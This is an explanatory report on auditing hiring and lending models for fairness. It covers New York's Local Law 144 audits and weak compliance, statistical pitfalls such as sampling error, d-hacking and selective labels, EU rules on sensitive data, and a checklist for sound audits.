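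People who accept a bias towards brunettes might not accept one based on race or sex, because hair colour has no comparable history of discrimination. The researchers removed the neutral option after a pilot, so participants with no preference had to express one. Many participants regarded an unfair result as a kind of inaccuracy, so they did not treat fairness and accuracy as separate goals.

In both studies, many people would have rejected all the models on offer. Harrison and colleagues found that for most pairs of models, participants preferred a human judge to either one, even when they considered a model unbiased. Participants in the study by Bosri and colleagues preferred human decisions in three of the four scenarios. A forced choice between two models can show which one people prefer, but not whether the public would accept it.

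### What stops a finding from changing the model

A developer may never see the choice that these experiments make explicit. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) tested eight AutoML tools, which train and compare many models automatically, on hiring data. Few displayed error rates or selection rates by group, or let users compare fairness with performance. Someone without specialist training who used such a tool to pick the top-scoring model would probably learn of a gap between groups only if somebody else audited the result.

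For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts who worked with New York City's hiring-audit law during its first six months. The employer pays for the audit, but a software vendor usually owns the model and holds much of the data. Auditors said that some vendors would not release data and that some confidentiality agreements blocked access. If an audit finds a disparity, the employer has to persuade the vendor to change the product, and the law does not require the vendor to do anything.

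Some clients refused to believe the results. One auditor compared the process to the stages of grief, beginning with the client insisting that it had supplied the wrong data. Other clients had not recorded sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools could not be biased. One had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women because the national population is roughly even.

Under this law, nobody has a duty to stop a tool from being used because of a bad audit result. Employers may not use a tool without a recent audit, but they may keep using one that the audit shows to be unequal. Auditors are not required to do anything after the report. Some also advise clients on how to reduce disparities, while others think this would compromise their independence. At some of the lending firms described earlier, modellers could not act on the audit results because they never saw them.

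These interviews help identify obstacles but cannot show how common those obstacles are. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and not every auditor with published work agreed to take part. Most of those who did had a commercial interest in how strictly cities regulate such tools.

### What New York's audits measure

The law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. It covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test such a tool every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

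The audit compares selection rates, or scoring rates if the tool produces scores. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for everyone in the sample. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get an impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. That just meets the 80 per cent rule of thumb, which the law does not impose.

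The audit does not test error rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 40 of each are suitable, and a tool advances 40 of each. If 32 of the men it advances are suitable but only 16 of the women, a suitable man has an 80 per cent chance of advancing and a suitable woman has a 40 per cent chance. The impact ratio would still be 1, because the tool advances men and women at the same rate. A practical reason for leaving out error rates is that employers, like lenders, seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done.

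The scoring rate can also miss disparities at higher cut-offs. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants could select groups at very different rates even if equal shares of each group score above the median.

### How many employers posted an audit

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for employers' audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the 391 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of hourly workers.

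These low figures do not prove that employers broke the law, because an employer may not use such a tool or may have decided that its tool does not count. A tool falls under the law only if its output outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human conclusion, so two firms could use the same software and have different duties. An outsider cannot tell a lawful absence from an unlawful one, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

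Some employers appear to withhold audits. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. This can make financial sense because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published disparity could support a much more expensive discrimination claim. One employer took down a report that showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

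Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits published by November 2024, in 44 reports. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had one. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study, in which only nine of 386 ratios were that low, because each report contains many ratios. If those nine were scattered at random over the study's 13 distinct reports, about half of the reports would contain at least one.

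A published audit can also be nearly meaningless. At least one used applicant scores from a random number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, so a reader could not tell how the tool performed for the employer that posted the audit. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Yet one auditor marked tools as passed even when this information was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and one vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening was free of bias. The experiment with misplaced warnings suggests that readers may give such labels more weight than the data.

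### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the State Comptroller concluded that enforcement was ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the department. The Comptroller also found at least 17 potential problems among 32 companies whose published audits the city had reviewed, where the city had found one.

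Even the Comptroller's count provides little information about employers that post nothing. Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of those known to have published audits. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its review was very unlikely to find any.

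The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to handle complaints better and to examine audits more carefully. It would not set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or investigate why it received so few. Job applicants are unlikely to report many violations themselves, since they rarely know whether software rejected them or whether the law covers it.

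### Why stated preferences and conduct differ

Many volunteers chose the fairer model, while few employers published an audit, but this does not show that employers care less about fairness. The volunteers saw two models side by side and could pick either at no cost. An employer usually has one tool, already bought, and its lawyers may see an audit mainly as evidence a future plaintiff could use. A manager who would choose the fairer model in the investment game might still keep the audit private on the lawyers' advice.

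The compliance record also measures disclosure, which is only one response to a gap. An employer could fix a tool without publishing anything, or publish an audit every year without changing the tool. The disparate-impact rules discussed earlier give firms a stronger reason to look for a fairer model, but those searches are mostly private too.

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. Participants in the bail and sentencing experiments might have approved of leaving these hiring decisions to people. Whether doing so helped applicants is unknown, because the law does not require an audit of human recruiters.

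## How reliable a group audit is

In the New York example, a hiring tool barely met the 80 per cent rule on a sample of 100 men and 100 women. The same tool could easily fall well above or below that line with another 200 applicants, since chance can move the difference in rates between two groups of 100 by about 14 points either way. Developers use such measurements to adjust thresholds, set penalties and choose between models, so errors in the audit carry over into those decisions.

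### Sampling error

How exactly an auditor can measure a group's true positive rate depends on the number of actual positives in that group, however large the whole dataset may be. A 95 per cent interval is a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated audits. The usual formula is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of actual positives)

For a group with 50 actual positives and a rate of 70 per cent, the margin of error is 13 points either way. The gap between two such groups has a wider margin, 18 points either way. Halving a margin takes four times as many people, so reducing the margin on one group's rate to 1 point would take about 8,000 actual positives.

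In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) calculate how many people an audit needs. In their example, a fifth of the people belong to the smaller group, a fifth of each group are positive, and the true positive rates are 95 per cent in one group and 90 per cent in the other. To have a 95 per cent chance of measuring the 5-point gap to within one point, an auditor needs at least 96,000 people with known outcomes. Only about 3,800 of them are positives in the smaller group, and this small number causes most of the uncertainty. Sampling the two groups in equal numbers would cut the total to about 53,000.

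Ji and colleagues also drew 1,000 random samples each of 50, 100 and 200 people from four public datasets. Many of the estimated gaps were two or three times the true size. A fairly large share had the wrong sign, so an auditor relying on them would have tried to help the group that was already better off.

### Why the largest gap is overstated

When an auditor compares many groups and reports the largest gap, sampling error tends to make that gap too large, because the highest rate tends to come from a group that was lucky in the sample and the lowest from one that was unlucky. For example, if the true positive rate were really 70 per cent in every group, and each group had 50 actual positives in the test records, the measured rates would still usually differ by chance and the auditor would report a gap.

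| Number of groups | Average largest gap, by chance alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 points |
| 5 | 15 points |
| 10 | 20 points |
| 20 | 24 points |

Fairlearn, a widely used toolkit, compares every pair of groups and reports the largest difference by default, as Simson, Pfisterer and Kern note in *One Model Many Scores* (2023).

A minimum group size removes the least reliable cases, such as the single Native American defendant in the COMPAS test records. But the minimum should apply to the number of people in each rate's denominator. For example, a group of 30 with a base rate of 20 per cent has about six actual positives, far too few to estimate a true positive rate. A minimum also drops the smallest groups from the audit, so the auditor should list them as unmeasured and, if possible, add records from other years.

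Bayesian estimates combine the data with an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. The simplest version that Ji and colleagues use treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If a model finds all five positives in a small group, the raw rate is 100 per cent and the usual formula gives an interval of zero width. The Bayesian estimate is (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 86 per cent, with an interval from 54 to almost 100 per cent.

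An auditor can also assume that the groups' true rates are similar, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. If true rates typically differ from the average by 3 points and the sampling error is 6.5 points, a group measured at 10 points below average gets an estimate of about 2 points below. This removes most of the exaggeration in the table, but it could also hide a small group for which the model really performs badly.

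### Learning from people whose outcomes are unknown

Auditors often have few outcomes but many scores. In the loan example, the lender could use the scores to calculate group B's true positive rate before anyone had repaid. The scores imply 60 + 80 = 140 good borrowers among the approved applicants and 360 in the whole group, so the rate is 140/360, or 39 per cent.

Scores can fill in for unknown outcomes only if they are calibrated. Ji and colleagues therefore use the people with known outcomes to correct each group's scores, then use the corrected scores to estimate outcomes for everyone else. The correction has three adjustable numbers per group. Their method assumes that these numbers are similar across groups, so the correction for a small group also draws on data from the larger ones.

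The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when the gap in true positive rates for a small neural network is estimated from 200 known outcomes.

| Dataset and groups | Raw rates | Simple Bayesian estimate | With unknown outcomes filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, men and women | 16.3 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Bank marketing, age groups | 16.8 | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| COMPAS, men and women | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
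| German credit, men and women | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The German data, an apparent exception, had a test set of only 334 records, so the 200 known outcomes were most of the data that defined the right answer. More seriously, the fuller method's intervals became too narrow as the number of known outcomes grew, probably because the three-number correction did not quite fit the real scores. The simple Bayesian intervals were about right, so an auditor could use the fuller method for the estimate and the simple one for the intervals.

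### Picking the model that looks fairest

When a developer measures many models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that measurement tends to understate the model's true gap, because the choice favors measurements that are low by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement is typically off by 3 points, independently of the others. The smallest measured gap will average about 2.5 points, but the same model will measure about 10 on fresh data. In a real search, the models differ and developers usually test them on some of the same people, so part of the apparent improvement is often real. Hays and colleagues expect the effect of chance to matter most when data are scarce. The developer can correct for it by measuring the chosen model again on records that weren't used to choose it.

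Chance differences between test results also let a developer choose a flattering test. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) define the term as selecting models, deliberately or by accident, based on fairness results that will not hold up elsewhere. It is short for discrimination hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until the result looks significant. Black et al. trained four kinds of model to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women, using ten random splits of each dataset into training and test records. The table gives the results for mortgage applications in Boston.

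| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on the split that most favours logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

A lender that reported only the best split could present the least fair of the four models as the fairest. On the German credit data, logistic regression had a gap of 0.8 points on its best split and 9.2 on average. The average gaps for all four models were between 8 and 9.3 points, so choosing the wrong model would have done little harm, but reporting a gap of 0.8 would still have been misleading.

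### Picking the groups and the measure

A developer can also keep the same model and change only how to evaluate it. Simson and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. They trained 61,440 models to predict from census records which Americans under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. They varied nine design choices across the models, such as the features and the threshold, and evaluated each model in 28 ways. Some evaluations compared white people with everyone else as a single group, while others compared every racial group separately. Some left out small groups or used only part of the test data, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens.

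The equalized-odds gap varied by at least 90 points across the 28 evaluations for 94.5 per cent of the models. One model with typical variation had a gap of 64 points under the standard evaluation and zero under another.

Merging groups can hide a gap by averaging their rates. If two minorities have the same number of actual positives, and true positive rates of 90 and 50 per cent, the merged group has a rate of 70 per cent. An audit would then find no gap with a majority whose rate is also 70 per cent.

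However, noise probably explains much of the variation. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01 per cent of the records, and one or two people can produce a gap of 100 points. Among the 61,440 designs, the choice of how to balance the split between training and test records explained the most variation, 37.5 per cent. That choice should hardly change what a model learns, so it may have mattered mainly by changing which members of the tiny groups were in the test records. The study is strong evidence that a developer can manipulate the largest gap when some groups are very small, but weaker evidence about gaps between large groups.

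*Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes changing the attributes that a measure covers from searching for a measure that the model happens to pass. In the loan example, the lender could do the second by truthfully reporting a precision of 70 per cent in both groups and leaving out the true positive rates of 78 and 39 per cent. Some remedies against p-hacking, such as committing to an analysis in advance, also work against tampering with attributes. Remedies against searching among measures are still at an early stage, according to the paper, and developers can often give a respectable reason for preferring one measure to another.

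American courts have generally expected plaintiffs to show that a disparity is statistically significant. Black and colleagues argue that firms claiming to be fair should face comparable scrutiny. A firm could find no significant gap just by testing very few people, so reporting that result would not be enough. With 50 actual positives in each group, even a gap of 17 points would not be significant. A better rule would require the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie below the permitted limit. With a limit of 5 points and true positive rates near 70 per cent, a firm would need about 650 actual positives in each group to meet that rule, even if it measured no gap.

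### Outcomes that nobody observed

Lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. They therefore cannot count the false negatives, which they need to audit true positive rates. The lender in the loan example would face this problem if it wanted to raise its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 and audited the new rule on its existing borrowers.

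| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers with a known outcome | 420 | 140 |
| Of these, approved at 0.7 | 240 | 80 |
| Measured true positive rate | 57% | 57% |
| All good borrowers | 540 | 360 |
| Actual true positive rate | 44% | 22% |

The audit finds no gap, although the true gap is 22 points. A larger sample of existing borrowers would only make the lender more confident in the wrong answer. Amsterdam's records had a related flaw because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate.

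The lender can estimate the missing outcomes from approved applicants with similar files, as Coston and colleagues did for the Australian bank. This assumes that applicants with similar files carry similar risks. There is also little data on applicants with the lowest scores, because few approved applicants resemble them. The lender could get a more reliable estimate by approving a random sample of the applicants it normally refuses, but this costs more. If it approved 100 of the 800 applicants it refuses in group B, about 28 would repay and 72 would default. Its estimate of the group's current true positive rate, which is really 39 per cent, would then have an interval of roughly 33 to 48 per cent.

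### Group membership that nobody recorded

An auditor without group labels can guess them, for example from surnames and addresses. Random mistakes in these guesses make the gap between groups look smaller. If the auditor put a fifth of each group in the loan example into the wrong group, selection rates of 60 and 20 per cent would appear as 52 and 28 per cent, and the apparent gap would shrink from 40 to 24 points.

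Mistakes in assigning people to groups can have the opposite effect when they are related to the decision. Suppose the auditor relies on addresses and counts 200 members of group B as group A because they live in richer areas, and the lender approves 100 of them. The selection rate is then 12.5 per cent for the people still counted as group B and 58 per cent for the enlarged group A, so the gap appears to be 46 points. The auditor can estimate these errors by asking a sample of people which group they belong to. An auditor who groups people by a different characteristic, as Narla did in grouping Lending Club borrowers by income, measures a different gap.

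Recording group membership directly can conflict with privacy law. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin, health and some other characteristics as special categories, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. The EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. Both the vendor of a credit model and a bank that buys it can therefore rely on this permission.

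According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, an organisation may still use the data only when this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not do. It must also limit their re-use, keep them secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The European Commission had proposed a weaker test of necessity. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies asked for strict necessity in January 2026. The final law adopted that standard.

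The European Disability Forum's *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) objects that the proposal made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. It considers this especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. The new provision indeed creates no duty to look for bias, and the AI Act's separate duties for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and essential services start only on 2 December 2027. The deletion rule may also complicate repeated audits. An organisation can keep the totals for each group, but it might have to collect people's data again to test an updated model on the same people.

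### Models and populations that change

Black and colleagues also tested models on new populations. They trained models on mortgage applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and applied them in a more rural area nearby. They did the same with income data from California and Tennessee. The gap in selection rates grew in all eight comparisons.

| Model | Boston area: gap before, after | Boston area: accuracy before, after | California to Tennessee: gap before, after |
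|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.7, 30.6 | 82%, 92% | 3.5, 9.7 |
| Decision tree | 6.8, 12.1 | 89%, 90% | 7.8, 10.2 |
| Random forest | 1.0, 5.9 | 91%, 95% | 8.8, 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1, 2.7 | 91%, 93% | 3.3, 11.5 |

In the Boston area, all four models became more accurate as their gaps grew, so a lender that monitored only overall accuracy would have thought they had improved. The accuracy figures are consistent with a Suffolk County test set of only 127 applications, so the smaller changes could be due to chance, but logistic regression's rise of 22 points is probably too large to be.

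Retraining can change the gap between groups even when the population stays the same, because similar models can differ in fairness. This is also why a search among them can find a fairer one. If a lender retrains every month, last month's audit does not cover the new model. There is little direct evidence of how gaps change over years in systems in use.

Narla proposes measuring the gap at regular intervals, adding up every excess over 11 points, and raising an alert once the total passes 10. A gap that stayed at 15 points would add 4 each time and trigger the alert at the third check. Narla tested this only on simulated drift. The method could raise many false alarms with small groups, because sampling error alone produces gaps.

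*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers a developer that wants to change its model during an audit, which can take months. An earlier method guards against manipulation by fixing the model's answers on a set of test cases, but it needs so many cases that the model can hardly change. In Ajarra and Basu's method, the developer instead declares which models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the current model's gap in selection rates from a random sample of its decisions. In a weak audit, the auditor finds one declared model whose gap matches, within a chosen margin and with a chosen probability. In a strong audit, the auditor finds every such model, so the developer can switch among them without changing the gap. Both audits are possible for any finite set of models, but neither is guaranteed for every infinite set of highly flexible ones.

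Requiring the gap to match rules out models that would narrow it. The lender's current threshold gives a selection gap of 40 points. Moving the threshold to 0.3 for everyone would cut the gap to 30 points, and moving it to 0.7 would cut it to 20, but neither rule would qualify. A regulator would presumably accept any model whose gap was no larger than the current one. The guarantee also assumes that the population stays the same. It covers only selection rates, so an approved update could still widen the gap in true positive rates.

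### What a sound audit should include

An auditor can guard against most of these errors with a few checks:

1. Before seeing any results, write down the groups, the measures, the threshold and the largest acceptable gap.
2. Test the model on people like those it will assess, using records that played no part in training it, choosing it or setting its thresholds.
3. For each group, give the number of actual positives and negatives, both error rates and their intervals, and name any group too small to measure.
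4. During development, repeat the measurement on several random splits, and report every result along with the number of models tried.
5. Say how many outcomes and group labels are missing or estimated, and show how far the gap moves under different assumptions about them.
6. Name the changes that will require a new audit, such as retraining, a different threshold or a new kind of applicant.

A developer could still tune a model to a test it knows in advance. Black and colleagues suggest that regulators test models on a hidden population, much as bank stress tests use scenarios the banks have not seen. Regulators would update this population regularly so that firms could not gradually learn it. Black and colleagues also want vendors with varied customers to supply a simple tool for testing a model on each customer's own data. That would help a New York employer whose vendor offers only an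 audit that pools applicants from several firms.
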